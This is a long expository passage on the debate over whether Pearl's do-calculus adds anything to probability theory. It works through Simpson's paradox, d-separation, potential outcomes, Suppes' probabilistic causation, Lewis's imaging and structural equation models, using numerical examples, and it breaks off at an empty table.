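# Whether counterfactual reasoning needs mathematics beyond probability theory: the debate over the do-calculus

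## What a probability distribution says about actions, and what it leaves out

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies effects, such as whether a drug cures a disease or how much smoking raises the risk of cancer. Researchers can measure an effect directly by assigning a treatment at random, but often they can't do this and have only records of what people did and what happened to them. In the 1990s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced a method for such cases. It draws causes as arrows in a diagram and adds to probability theory a symbol, do, for setting a variable from outside. Three rules, called the do-calculus, govern expressions that contain the symbol. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued ever since over whether this was a real addition to mathematics or a convenient way of writing ordinary probability,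 even where Pearl's method and ordinary probability give the same numbers.

### 850 patients

A variable is anything that can take more than one value, such as a patient's age or whether she recovered. The joint distribution of several variables gives the probability of every combination of their values. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019) uses one small enough to check by hand. It covers 850 patients and three variables with two values each: T, whether the patient had the treatment; Y, whether the patient recovered; and Z, an unnamed third fact about the patient.

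| Z | T | Not recovered (Y = 0) | Recovered (Y = 1) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (untreated) | 150 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 (treated) | 180 | 180 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 (untreated) | 50 | 200 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 (treated) | 4 | 36 | 0.9 |

Dividing the eight counts by 850 gives the joint distribution P(z, t, y). For example, the probability that a randomly drawn patient has Z = 1, was treated and recovered is 36/850, or about 0.04. This treats the frequencies as exact probabilities, since sampling error, though it matters in practice, plays no part in the dispute. The distribution is observational because nobody intervened in who was treated.

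Conditioning on a fact means filtering the table. To get P(y | t), the probability of recovery given treatment, we discard the untreated patients and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Of 400 treated patients, 216 recovered, a rate of 0.54. Of 450 untreated patients, 250 recovered, a rate of 0.56, so the treatment looks slightly worse than no treatment. But if we also filter by Z, the treatment looks better in both groups, with recovery rates of 0.5 against 0.25 where Z = 0 and 0.9 against 0.8 where Z = 1.

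This reversal goes by the name of Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, and the arithmetic behind it is innocent. An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates within the groups:

P(y | t) = P(y | t, Z = 0) P(Z = 0 | t) + P(y | t, Z = 1) P(Z = 1 | t)

Patients with Z = 1 tend to recover whether or not they are treated. They make up 56 per cent of the untreated group (250 of 450) but only 10 per cent of the treated group (40 of 400). This imbalance is large enough to hide the treated group's better results.

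That explains the numbers without helping a doctor who has to decide about the next patient. It matters what Z is. If Z is the patient's sex, it may influence who takes the treatment, and the treatment cannot influence it. If Z is blood pressure at the end of the study, the treatment may well have changed it. The 850 patients fall into the same eight cells either way. One can build up the joint distribution as P(z) P(t | z) P(y | t, z), as if Z came first, or as P(t) P(z | t) P(y | t, z), as if treatment came first. For the last cell of the table the two products are

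(290/850) × (40/290) × (36/40) = 36/850

(400/850) × (40/400) × (36/40) = 36/850

and the other seven cells agree in the same way, because both products are just rules for multiplying out one table.

In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) present the same figures for 700 patients twice, first split by sex and then split by blood pressure after treatment. They judge the drug by the separate recovery rates for men and women in the first version, and by the combined rate in the second. They choose which rates to use based on knowledge about drugs, sex and blood pressure that is not in the figures.

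### Seeing, setting, and what would have happened

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about such a system into three kinds, which he labels seeing, doing and imagining. This classification is still standard, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains it with examples about symptoms, aspirin and regret.

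A question about seeing is about what to expect after learning a fact. If a doctor learns that one of the 850 patients had the treatment, she should put that patient's chance of recovery at 0.54. Every question of this kind can be answered by filtering.

A question about doing concerns what would happen if someone set a variable, such as what fraction of people would recover if a health service gave everybody the treatment. The probabilities that would then hold form the interventional distribution, which Pearl writes P(y | do(t)), where do(t) means that someone sets the treatment to t. P(y | t) describes the people who happened to get the treatment, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that matter to recovery.

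When P(y | t) and P(y | do(t)) differ, the effect of T on Y is confounded, usually because a third factor influences both. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) give an example in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*. In their model, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches also last longer, so the expected length of a headache rises with the dose even when aspirin has no effect. In data they simulated with an aspirin that does work, bigger doses still went with longer headaches, so someone choosing a dose from P(y | t) would wrongly avoid aspirin. Among people whose headaches were about equally bad, bigger doses went with shorter headaches.

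The remaining kind of question, a counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, 184 of the 400 treated patients did not recover, and we can ask whether one of them would have recovered without the treatment. This question combines an observed fact (she was treated and did not recover) with a contrary supposition (she was not treated) about the same person. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) gives the general form: given that X and Y took certain values, what can one say about Y had X been set to another value?

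Pearl separates counterfactual questions from questions about actions because even a perfect experiment cannot answer counterfactual questions directly. An experimenter can compare treated people with untreated people, but cannot go back and withhold the drug from someone who has already taken it. Pearl holds that each kind of question needs more information than the one before it, a claim that was later proved under certain conditions.

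### Arrows as a record of independence

Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third if this is true once the third is known. A fire nearby and a ringing smoke detector are dependent, but someone who already knows whether there is smoke learns nothing more about the detector from hearing about the fire.

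A Bayesian network is a way of recording such facts in a graph whose arrows never form a cycle. Each variable gets a table of probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows into it, and the joint distribution is the product of these tables. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, uses a garden path. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, either of those can make the path wet, and a wet path is slippery:

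P(season) P(rain | season) P(sprinkler | season) P(wet | rain, sprinkler) P(slippery | wet)

If every variable has two values, a full joint table needs 31 separate numbers, while this product needs only 11 because some arrows are absent. For example, no arrow runs from season to slippery, because once one knows whether the path is wet, the season makes no further difference to whether it is slippery.

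The rule for reading independences off a larger graph is called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). It is based on how three variables in a row can depend on one another.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a middle variable. For example, a switch closes a circuit and the circuit lights a bulb, though either step occasionally fails. The switch's position is correlated with whether the bulb is lit. But among cases where the circuit is closed, knowing the switch's position doesn't help predict whether the bulb is lit.

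In a fork, the middle variable influences both of the others. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise and fall together across the year, but they are unrelated among days of the same temperature.

In a collider, both arrows point into the middle variable, and filtering on that variable has the reverse effect: it can make two variables dependent even though neither influences the other. *Causal Inference in Statistics* gives the example of two independent fair coins and a bell that rings if at least one lands heads. If the bell rings, three equally likely results remain, and the first coin shows heads in two of them, so its probability of heads is 2/3. That probability falls to 1/2 if we learn that the second coin landed heads, and rises to 1 if we learn that it landed tails. Filtering on indirect evidence of the bell also makes the coins dependent. Suppose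 a witness always reports the bell when it rings and wrongly reports it half the time when it is silent. Given a report, the first coin's probability of heads is 0.5/0.875, or about 0.57, and it still falls to 1/2 if we learn that the second coin landed heads.

A set of variables S blocks a path between two variables if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has nothing downstream of it in S. If S blocks every path, it d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given S in every distribution the network can produce. If any path stays open, they are normally dependent given S, unless the numbers happen to cancel exactly.

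In the garden path example, two routes connect rain and the sprinkler, a fork at "season" and a collider at "wet". Conditioning on the season blocks the first, and the collider blocks the second by itself, so rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season. If we also learn that the path is slippery, they become dependent again, because slipperiness is downstream of the collider. Learning that the sprinkler was off then makes rain more likely.

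### Graphs that no observation can tell apart

The arrows described so far need not be causal. Pearl's simplest example is a network with one arrow, from fire to smoke. The network with the arrow reversed can represent the same joint distribution, using Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of smoke and of fire given smoke. Yet clearing the smoke does not stop the fire, although putting out the fire stops the smoke.

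Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and observational data alone cannot distinguish them. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables, whatever the arrows' directions, and have the same colliders whose two parents are not joined by an arrow. The chain from switch to bulb is therefore equivalent to the chain from bulb to switch, and to a fork with the circuit in the middle. No other graph is equivalent to the one for the coins and the bell, so data can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow, assuming that independences in the data do not come from effects that happen to cancel out.

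The data from the 850 patients can't show in this way whether Z influences T or T influences Z. Z and T are related, and each is related to recovery. The graphs for both directions connect all three pairs of variables, so neither graph implies any independence that could be tested, even with more patients.

A causal graph is a Bayesian network whose arrows also describe what changes when someone sets a variable from outside. The two graphs for the patients therefore make different predictions. If Z influences T, imposing the treatment leaves Z unchanged, but if T influences Z, imposing the treatment changes Z. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who think ordinary probability is enough, accept that one may choose freely among equivalent graphs when only recording independences, but not when predicting interventions.

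A causal quantity is identifiable if the assumptions and the observational distribution together determine its value. Choosing a graph sometimes supplies enough assumptions for this. If there are no hidden influences, P(y | do(t)) is identifiable under either of the two graphs for the 850 patients, though its value differs between them.

Hidden influences can make it impossible to work out the effect of an action from observed probabilities alone. Michael Nielsen's *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?* retells the dispute over smoking, in which the statistician Ronald Fisher and others suggested that an unobserved factor, perhaps a gene, made people both crave nicotine and develop lung cancer. An invented example shows why this was hard to refute from correlations. Suppose half of a population smokes, and 20 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers get cancer.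 If smoking causes the whole difference, making everyone smoke would give a cancer rate of 20 per cent. But if the difference is caused by a gene that all smokers and no non-smokers carry, making everyone smoke would leave the rate at 11 per cent. The records of smoking and cancer would be identical in both cases. So P(cancer | do(smoking)), the cancer rate if everyone were made to smoke, is not identifiable from such records, however many there are, unless somebody measures the gene or adds an assumption.

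### Four claims in one slogan

Pearl argues that probability theory cannot express facts such as "mud does not cause rain", so causal reasoning needs a new operator and a calculus for using it. Many statisticians and some machine-learning researchers reply that ordinary probability is enough, as long as the model describes the system both when it is observed and when someone intervenes on it.

Put like that, it sounds like one disagreement. At least four claims are in play, and people move between them without notice.

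Observations alone do not determine the effects of actions. The two readings of Z show this, and the main parties to the debate accept it. Lattimore and Rohde, who set out to do without the do-calculus, say that raw data cannot yield causal conclusions without further assumptions.

The language claim is that one cannot state causal facts using only probabilities of the observed variables. The claim is about what one can write down, whether or not one could ever learn it. Suppose a pharmacologist is certain that the treatment does not affect Z. Nothing in P(z, t, y) records her certainty, since its eight numbers would be the same if she were wrong. Pearl (2001) makes the same complaint in *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I am Only a Half-Bayesian*, where he argues that one can write the probability of a disease given a symptom, but not that the symptom does not cause the disease. The claim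 depends heavily on the restriction to observed variables. Pearl defines a statistical concept as one that can be defined from their distribution and a causal concept as one that cannot, and the language claim follows almost directly from these definitions.

The much stronger necessity claim is that no enlarged probability model can express causal facts either, even one with extra variables for the system after somebody has acted on it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues deny this and trace the whole debate to a narrow use of the word "statistical". Pearl's 2001 paper is hard to place because its definitions mention only observed variables, but Pearl concludes that any systematic approach to causes must acquire new notation.

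The usefulness claim is that a separate causal notation makes the work easier or safer, whether or not one could manage without it. One can reject the necessity claim and still accept this one, as several opponents do. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say they do not want to discard Pearl's framework, and Lattimore and Rohde credit the do-calculus with results about hidden common causes that their own method can reproduce but has no systematic way of finding.

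"Causal reasoning needs new mathematics" can mean the language claim, the necessity claim or the usefulness claim. An argument for one may not support the others. For example, the table of 850 patients, with its two incompatible graphs, is good evidence for the language claim but no evidence for the necessity claim.

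## Attempts to state causes in probabilities, 1923 to 1981

Statisticians and philosophers were trying to express causal facts in terms of probability long before Pearl proposed a symbol for setting a variable. Four of their attempts still matter to the argument. Each uses ordinary probabilities but must add something to the joint distribution of the observed variables: unobserved outcomes, the order of events in time, a notion of which possible worlds are close to each other, or a judgement about which cases are alike. Much of the later debate is about whether such additions amount to new mathematics.

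### Outcomes that nobody saw

In 1923 Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician working on agricultural trials, wanted to compare the yields of several crop varieties on a field divided into plots, each of which could grow only one variety in a season. He wrote down a yield for every variety on every plot, including the yields that nobody would ever harvest. He pictured one urn per variety, containing a ball for each plot marked with that variety's yield. When someone draws a plot's ball from one urn, that plot's balls are removed from all the others. Neyman wanted to estimate the difference between the averages of two full urns. He showed that if the experimenter assigns varieties to plots at random, the difference between the average harvested yields is an unbiased estimate of it.

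Donald Rubin, an American statistician, extended this scheme in 1974 to studies without random assignment. He defined a treatment's causal effect on a unit, such as a patient or a plot, as the difference between the results the unit would have under that treatment and under the alternative. Statisticians call these results potential outcomes, and write Y(1) for the outcome a patient would have with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same patient, so most of the work concerns averages over many people.

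In 1978 Rubin put the potential outcomes, the treatment and the background facts into one Bayesian model, as random variables with a single joint distribution. For the 850 patients, four two-valued variables, Z, T, Y(0) and Y(1), replace the original three, so the table grows from eight cells to 16. Filling it in takes 15 free numbers, and the data supply only seven. The probability that a patient would recover with the treatment and not without it, P(Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 1), is an ordinary probability in this model.

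Two assumptions connect the larger table with the smaller one. One is consistency, which means that a patient who got treatment t shows the outcome Y(t): if T = t, then Y = Y(t). This assumption fails if "the treatment" covers two different doses, or if one patient's treatment affects another patient's outcome, as happens with vaccination.

Ignorability, in the form most textbooks now use, means that among patients with the same Z, the treatment they got is independent of the pair Y(0), Y(1). Doctors may treat patients with Z = 0 more often than the rest, but among patients with the same Z, they may not select for treatment those who would do especially well on it. Each group of patients with the same Z must also include some who were treated and some who were not.

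The derivation then takes three lines. The overall probability is a weighted average over the groups:

P(Y(t) = y) = Σ P(Y(t) = y | Z = z) P(Z = z), summing over z

By ignorability, looking only at the patients in a group who got treatment t changes nothing:

= Σ P(Y(t) = y | T = t, Z = z) P(Z = z)

By consistency, those patients' potential outcome under t is the outcome they had:

= Σ P(Y = y | T = t, Z = z) P(Z = z)

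The last line, known as the adjustment formula, contains only observed variables. It differs from the ordinary formula for P(y | t) in its weights, which are P(z) instead of P(z | t). Each group counts according to its share of all patients, whatever its share of the treated. For the 850 patients, the recovery rates under universal treatment and under no treatment come to

(560/850) × 0.5 + (290/850) × 0.9 = 541/850, or about 0.64

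(560/850) × 0.25 + (290/850) × 0.8 = 372/850, or about 0.44

So the treatment raises recovery by 20 percentage points, although the raw recovery rates, 0.54 with treatment and 0.56 without, made it look slightly harmful. This conclusion holds if Z is something like sex. If Z is blood pressure at the end of the study, ignorability given Z is not believable. In that case, if nothing influenced both treatment and recovery, T is independent of the potential outcomes without grouping by Z, and the raw rates are the right ones to compare.

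No amount of data of this kind can test ignorability, because ignorability concerns outcomes that nobody saw. Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 450 untreated patients might have recovered on the treatment, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 216/850 to 666/850, or 0.25 to 0.78. Tossing a coin for each patient makes ignorability true by design, which is why Neyman did not have to assume it in his trial.

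Potential outcomes are the best early evidence against the necessity claim. P(Y(t) = y) can be used in place of P(y | do(t)), and every step of the derivation is either a theorem of ordinary probability or an assumption stated in its terms. They don't refute the language claim, because Y(t) is not an observed variable. A defender of Pearl can answer that Y(t) is itself causal notation and that the axioms of probability don't define "would have". This is true, but they don't define "recovered" either. The more serious worry concerns the usefulness claim, since a doctor may find it hard to say whether treatment is independent of a pair of unseen outcomes given Z.

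### Earlier, more probable, and not screened off

In a 1970 monograph, the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes set out to define "cause" using only probabilities and the order of events in time, without unseen outcomes. Suppes (1984) restates the definitions in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*. An event B is a prima facie cause of an event A if B happens earlier and P(A | B) is greater than P(A). His example is a study of inoculation against cholera. Of the 818 people in the study, 749 escaped the disease (a rate of 0.916). Of the 279 inoculated people, 276 escaped it (0.989). Inoculation is therefore a prima facie cause of escaping cholera.

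Many prima facie causes are spurious. In *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences*, Suppes gives the example of a falling barometer, which comes before a storm but does not cause it. By his test, a prima facie cause B of A is spurious if one can sort the possibilities at some earlier time into classes such that, within every class, B makes no difference to the probability of A. Philosophers then say that the earlier factor screens B off from A. A prima facie cause that is not screened off in this way is genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* credits the same requirement to Hans Reichenbach, an earlier philosopher of science.

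Weinberger's *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* gives an example of a common cause with two effects. A strong Belgian beer makes the drinker happy tonight and gives him a headache tomorrow. His mood helps to predict the headache, but not once we know whether he drank the beer.

Suppes himself noticed that anyone who has already seen the data can invent an earlier event that makes any prima facie cause spurious. In the cholera study, for example, someone could list the names of the 69 people who fell ill. People had their names before anybody inoculated them, and once we know whether a person's name is on the list, inoculation adds nothing to our prediction. Suppes proposed to count causes as genuine only relative to a given set of concepts, which would exclude such lists. This repair is sensible, but the decisive choice of concepts then depends on somebody's existing opinion about what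 sort of thing could protect people from cholera.

A second difficulty is that a cause need not raise the probability of its effect. Weinberger recounts a 1976 example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. The contraceptive pill can cause blood clots through its chemistry, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. With invented numbers, suppose that half of a group of women would become pregnant without the pill, and that the risk of a clot is 3 in 1,000 for pregnant women and 1 in 1,000 for the others. The average risk without the pill is then 2 in 1,000. Now suppose that the pill prevents every pregnancy, but its chemistry raises the risk for women who are not pregnant to 2 in 1,000. The probability of a clot is the same with the pill as without it, so the pill is not even a prima facie cause, although it affects the risk in two ways.

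In *A critique of Suppes' theory of probabilistic causality*, Otte (1981) raised the more damaging objection that different causal arrangements can have all the same probabilities. For example, a switch might control two lamps. Someone turns the switch on half the time. Lamp A lights one second later, and lamp B lights one second after that. When the switch is off, both lamps stay dark. Two designs would produce this behavior. In a branching design, separate wires run from the switch to each lamp, with a delay on the wire to B. In a chained design, the only wire runs to lamp A, and a light sensor next to A turns on B.

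A log of the switch and lamps would look the same for the branching wires and the chain, with everything on half the time, everything off the other half, and always the same order. So any definition built from probabilities and timing must yield the same answer for both designs on whether lamp A's lighting causes lamp B's, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Lamp A's lighting raises the probability of B's from 1/2 to 1. Once we know that the switch is on, lamp A's lighting does not change the probability of B's, and when the switch is off, lamp A never lights, so there is nothing to compare. Whether one counts this as screening off affects the answer for both designs alike. Unscrewing the bulb from lamp A would show which design is in the wall, because B would still light with branching wires but not with the chain.

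The example depends partly on the lamps being perfectly reliable. Spohn remarks in *Direct and Indirect Causes* that all probabilistic theories of causation get into serious trouble with probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. If lamp A occasionally failed by itself, the logs would differ between the wirings, because with branching wires B would still light when A failed.

But the trouble returns if the log omits a part. In a noisier chain, lamp A matches the switch 90 per cent of the time, and lamp B matches lamp A 90 per cent of the time. In a rival design, a relay hidden in the wall matches the switch 90 per cent of the time, lamp A always matches the relay, and lamp B matches the relay 90 per cent of the time. The switch and lamps have the same joint distribution in both designs, and every combination of on and off has some probability. With the switch on, lamp B lights in 82 per cent of all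 cases and in 90 per cent of those in which lamp A is lit, so the switch doesn't screen off lamp A from lamp B. Applied to the log, Suppes' test therefore classifies lamp A as a genuine cause of lamp B in both designs, even though unscrewing lamp A in the relay design has no effect on lamp B.

A follower of Suppes may insist that the relay belongs among the earlier events even if no log recorded it. Pearl objects that conditioning on the whole past goes beyond the observed variables, and so beyond what he counts as statistics. The definition gives wrong answers if it covers only recorded events, but if it covers every earlier event, nobody can apply it without first deciding which events are relevant.

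Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, concluded in 1979 that nobody can define causes from non-causal facts alone. In her own account, the investigator holds fixed the other causes of the effect, except those that the candidate cause brings about, so the account requires causal knowledge from the start. Spohn nevertheless defends a purely probabilistic definition of direct causes, relative to a fixed list of variables, and Papineau (2025) offers a theory of what causation is, meant to explain why researchers can infer causes from probabilities at all. Suppes' attempt still strengthens the language claim. He added the order of events to the probabilities of observed variables, which is more than Pearl's claim allows for, and even that combination fails for the lamps. The lamps are not evidence for the necessity claim, because Suppes never included the unscrewed bulb in his model.

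### The probability of an "if"

In 1976 David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, proved that P(C | A) cannot be the probability of a proposition "if A then C", although people often read it aloud as "the probability of C if A". His proof uses only school algebra.

Write A → C for the proposition "if A then C". Suppose that P(A → C) = P(C | A) always, meaning for every choice of A and C and whatever else one has learned. Choose A and C so that "A and C" and "A and not C" both have some probability. Split the probability of the conditional into two cases:

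P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) P(C) + P(A → C | not C) P(not C)

Now suppose we learn that C is true. The supposed equality still has to hold, so

P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1

If instead we learn that C is false, then by the same reasoning

P(A → C | not C) = P(C | A and not C) = 0

Putting both values into the split gives

P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C)

But we supposed that P(A → C) equals P(C | A). So P(C | A) = P(C), and learning A never changes the probability of C. This is false for a fair die, where the probability of a six is 1/6, but 1/3 given an even number.

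The proof depends on the word "always", which requires the conditional to be one fixed proposition whose probability keeps matching the conditional probability as evidence comes in. The proof does not apply if the meaning of "if" can shift with the speaker's evidence, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in the same year. But that is hard to accept for anyone who wants "if we gave her the drug, she would recover" to be a fact about the patient.

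Lewis also showed that an operation he called imaging does give the probability of a conditional, if the conditional is read as Robert Stalnaker proposed. On that reading, "if A then C" is true if C holds in the nearest possible world in which A holds, where a possible world is one complete way things might be. The probability of the conditional is then the probability of C after imaging on A. Both conditioning and imaging take all probability away from the worlds where A is false. As Pearl explains in *Causal, Casual and Curious*, conditioning spreads that probability over all the remaining worlds in proportion to what they already had, while imaging moves each excluded world's share to the worlds closest to it.

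An example with four possible worlds and invented numbers shows this. A barometer's needle is either low or high, and a storm either comes or doesn't.

| World | At first | Conditioning on a low needle | Imaging on a low needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low needle, storm | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Low needle, no storm | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| High needle, storm | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| High needle, no storm | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

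Somebody who sees a low needle should expect a storm with probability 0.75. Imaging instead moves the probability of each high-needle world to the nearest low-needle world, which is naturally the one with the same weather. The 0.1 from the stormy high-needle world moves to the stormy low-needle world, and the 0.5 from the calm high-needle world moves to the calm low-needle world. The probability of a storm is still 0.4 after imaging, which is the right answer for somebody who pushes the needle down with a finger.

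This answer is right only because the notion of nearness was right. A sailor who thinks that the needle controls the weather might hold that the nearest low-needle world to a calm, high-needle one is stormy. The calm, high-needle world's probability of 0.5 then moves to the stormy world too, and imaging gives a storm a probability of 0.9. He and the meteorologist started from the same four numbers. Their disagreement about causes is now a disagreement about which worlds are nearest, much as it was a disagreement about the direction of an arrow in the case of the 850 patients.

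Pearl has shown that his do-operator is a kind of imaging under two conditions. First, worlds count as equally near if they agree on the direct causes of the variable being set, which his framework lists in an equation for each variable. Second, equally near worlds share the incoming probability in proportion to the probability they already had. For the needle, the direct cause is the weather, so the probability stays with worlds of the same weather and the result is again 0.4.

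Now suppose that an outside intervention sets the weather to "storm". In this small model nothing causes the weather, so all stormy worlds are equally near, and the calm worlds' probability of 0.6 is divided three to one between stormy worlds with a low needle and stormy worlds without one. The probability of a low needle becomes 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, which equals P(low needle | storm). From weather to needle, setting a storm and observing one give the same probability, as they should.

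Lewis' proof bears on the language claim. The conditioning bar is the only notation in probability theory that resembles an "if", and no proposition has the probabilities that the bar would give it. Imaging weighs against the necessity claim, because it produces an ordinary distribution and the conditional is an ordinary event, namely a set of worlds. Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* goes further, proving that in causal models without cycles, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities and that both are conditional probabilities. The condition has to include more than the event itself, since conditioning on the low needle gives 0.75 and imaging gives 0.4.

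### One table, two recommendations

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, considered a smaller version of the puzzle of the 850 patients. They approached it as Bayesians who take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. Their 80 patients divide as follows.

| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
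| Women | 2 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| All | 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

In Lindley and Novick's 1981 example, 50 per cent of treated patients recover, against 40 per cent of untreated patients, but the recovery rate with treatment is ten points lower among both men and women. They think it clear that a new patient of unknown sex should not get the treatment. They then keep the same numbers but replace treatment and control with white and black varieties of a plant, recovery with high yield, and men and women with tall and short plants. Now the white variety, which corresponds to the treatment, seems the better one to sow.

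Their explanation rests on exchangeability, an idea of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Units are exchangeable in some quantity if your joint probabilities for their values stay the same however you shuffle the units. Someone tossing a bent coin would give heads, heads, tails the same probability as heads, tails, heads, so for her the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, since a long run of heads would lead her to expect more heads. De Finetti proved a theorem connecting such judgements with frequencies. If a new unit is exchangeable with a large number of old ones, the probability for the new unit is the frequency among the old.

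Units can also be exchangeable in one quantity given another without being exchangeable in the second given the first. Lindley and Novick consider a diagnostic test used in a new city where the disease is more common. A new patient there may be exchangeable with the old ones in test result given disease, but not in disease given test result. The doctor therefore cannot reuse the old frequency of disease among people who test positive. He has to calculate a new one with Bayes' rule, using the disease's prevalence in the new city.

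In the medical story, they judge patients exchangeable in recovery given treatment and sex. That supplies the four rates inside the table: 0.6 and 0.2 for treated men and women, 0.7 and 0.3 for untreated ones. It doesn't supply the chance that a new treated patient is a man. In the table, 75 per cent of the treated patients are men, perhaps because the doctor distrusted the treatment and held it back from women. But nobody can let an unknown sex influence a decision, so for the new patient they judge sex and treatment independent and put the chance at one half:

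With treatment: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4

Without treatment: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5

In the farming example, they judge plants of the same variety jointly exchangeable in yield and height. The overall rates of 0.5 and 0.4 then apply directly, so the farmer should sow white.

The farmer chooses white plants even though black plants do better among both the tall and the short. This looks like a breach of the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is that if you prefer one act when some event is true, and also when it is false, you should prefer it when you don't know. Lindley and Novick answer that the farmer can no longer choose the variety once a plant is tall. They add, following the psychologist Frederic Lord, that the trial provides no evidence about white plants that somebody *makes* grow tall. Pearl later expressed this distinction between growing tall and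 being made to grow tall with the do-operator.

Lindley and Novick (1981) praise Suppes' monograph and quote Rubin's definition of a causal effect, but they do not discuss causation itself because the idea "does not seem to be well-defined". They hope that exchangeability might one day help to define it.

Pearl found Lindley and Novick's explanation remarkable. By his account, they had shown that the right calculation depends on the story behind the table, because a treatment doesn't change a patient's sex but a plant's variety does change its height. They then attributed the difference to exchangeability, which is just as untestable from the table and much harder to think about, but can be written as a probability. Pearl argues that Bayesians will accept almost any expert judgement expressed as a probability, but grow suspicious when the same judgement is stated as a plain sentence about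 causes.

The paper supports his view. Lindley and Novick explain the different judgement in the farming story by writing that yield and height result from the variety. For allocating treatments, they advise attending only to factors that exist beforehand, such as sex, and ignoring those that the allocation influences, such as height. "Result" and "influence" are causal words, and the choice between two judgements of exchangeability depends on them.

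Lindley and Novick's arithmetic contains no causal symbol. It gets the right answer by treating the next patient, whose treatment somebody is about to decide, as a new unit for whom the old link between sex and treatment is absent. This counts against the necessity claim, because probability can express the causal judgement once the model includes the case somebody is about to act on. Pearl's complaint still supports the usefulness claim, since even two Bayesians determined to avoid causal talk used it to decide which probabilities to write down.

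## The do-operator and the do-calculus, 1993 to 2006

Pearl's do-operator comes from a method economists used long before Lindley and Novick cut the link between sex and treatment. The economists broke links in a similar way, but with equations instead of judgements about exchangeability.

The equations go back further, to 1921, when the American geneticist Sewall Wright published a way to study systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a leftover term. He drew an arrow from each cause to its effect. To work out the correlation between two variables, he multiplied the weights along each path joining them and added up the products. The arrows came from prior knowledge, or from a hypothesis whose consequences he wanted to see, and he didn't claim to infer causes from correlations.

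Economists took up similar equations, and Strotz and Wold (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, asked what it means to interpret a parameter in such a system causally. By Pearl's account, they were the first to describe an intervention explicitly as "wiping out" an equation. He illustrates the idea with a manufacturer whose price has followed cost for years, so that price = f(cost), and who now considers doubling the price. One predicts the result by replacing that equation with the new price, leaving the other equations unchanged and solving the system again.

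Several people then worked out how the deletion changes probabilities. James Robins, an epidemiologist, had a version in 1986. The statistician Stephen Fienberg conjectured the formula in a seminar in 1991, and Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines of Carnegie Mellon University published a general form, the Manipulation Theorem, in a 1993 book. In a later account, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues also trace the theory of interventions to Strotz and Wold. Pearl added a symbol for the deletion and three rules for calculating with it, first in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994) and then at greater length in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995).

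### Deleting an equation

A structural causal model has one equation per variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and a random background term, which stands for everything the modeller left out. The background terms are independent of one another, so an unmeasured factor that influences two variables has to appear as a variable of its own. An arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. For the 850 patients, if Z influences who gets treated, the equations are

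Z = f(e1)

T = g(Z, e2)

Y = h(T, Z, e3)

Pearl leaves the functions and the distributions of the background terms open. For example, each background term can be a random number between 0 and 1. Then Z is 1 if e1 is below 290/850. T is 1 if e2 is below 360/560 for a patient with Z = 0, or below 40/290 for a patient with Z = 1. Y is 1 if e3 is below the table's recovery rate for that patient's Z and T. A computer applying these three rules many times would reproduce the table's proportions.

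The operation do(T = 1) replaces the second line with T = 1. P(y | do(T = 1)) is defined as the distribution of Y that the altered model generates. The definition assumes that the other lines stay the same, which can be false in the real world. If treating everybody left a hospital short of nurses, the recovery rates in the third line would change too.

The effect on the probabilities is simple. Before the intervention, the joint distribution is P(z) P(t | z) P(y | t, z). The deleted equation was responsible for the middle factor, so that factor goes:

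P(z, y | do(t)) = P(z) P(y | t, z)

For any number of variables, the truncated product formula multiplies together each variable's probability given its parents, leaving out the factor for the variable that somebody sets. It gives probability zero to every combination of values that contradicts the chosen value.

Summing over z gives the adjustment formula, so the truncated product agrees with potential outcomes for the 850 patients. Both give a recovery rate of 0.636 if everyone is treated and 0.438 if nobody is.

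If treatment influences Z instead, the factor for T is P(t). Deleting it leaves P(z | t) P(y | t, z), and summing over z gives P(y | t), the raw recovery rate.

| Assumed graph | Recovery if nobody is treated | Recovery if everybody is treated |
|---|---|---|
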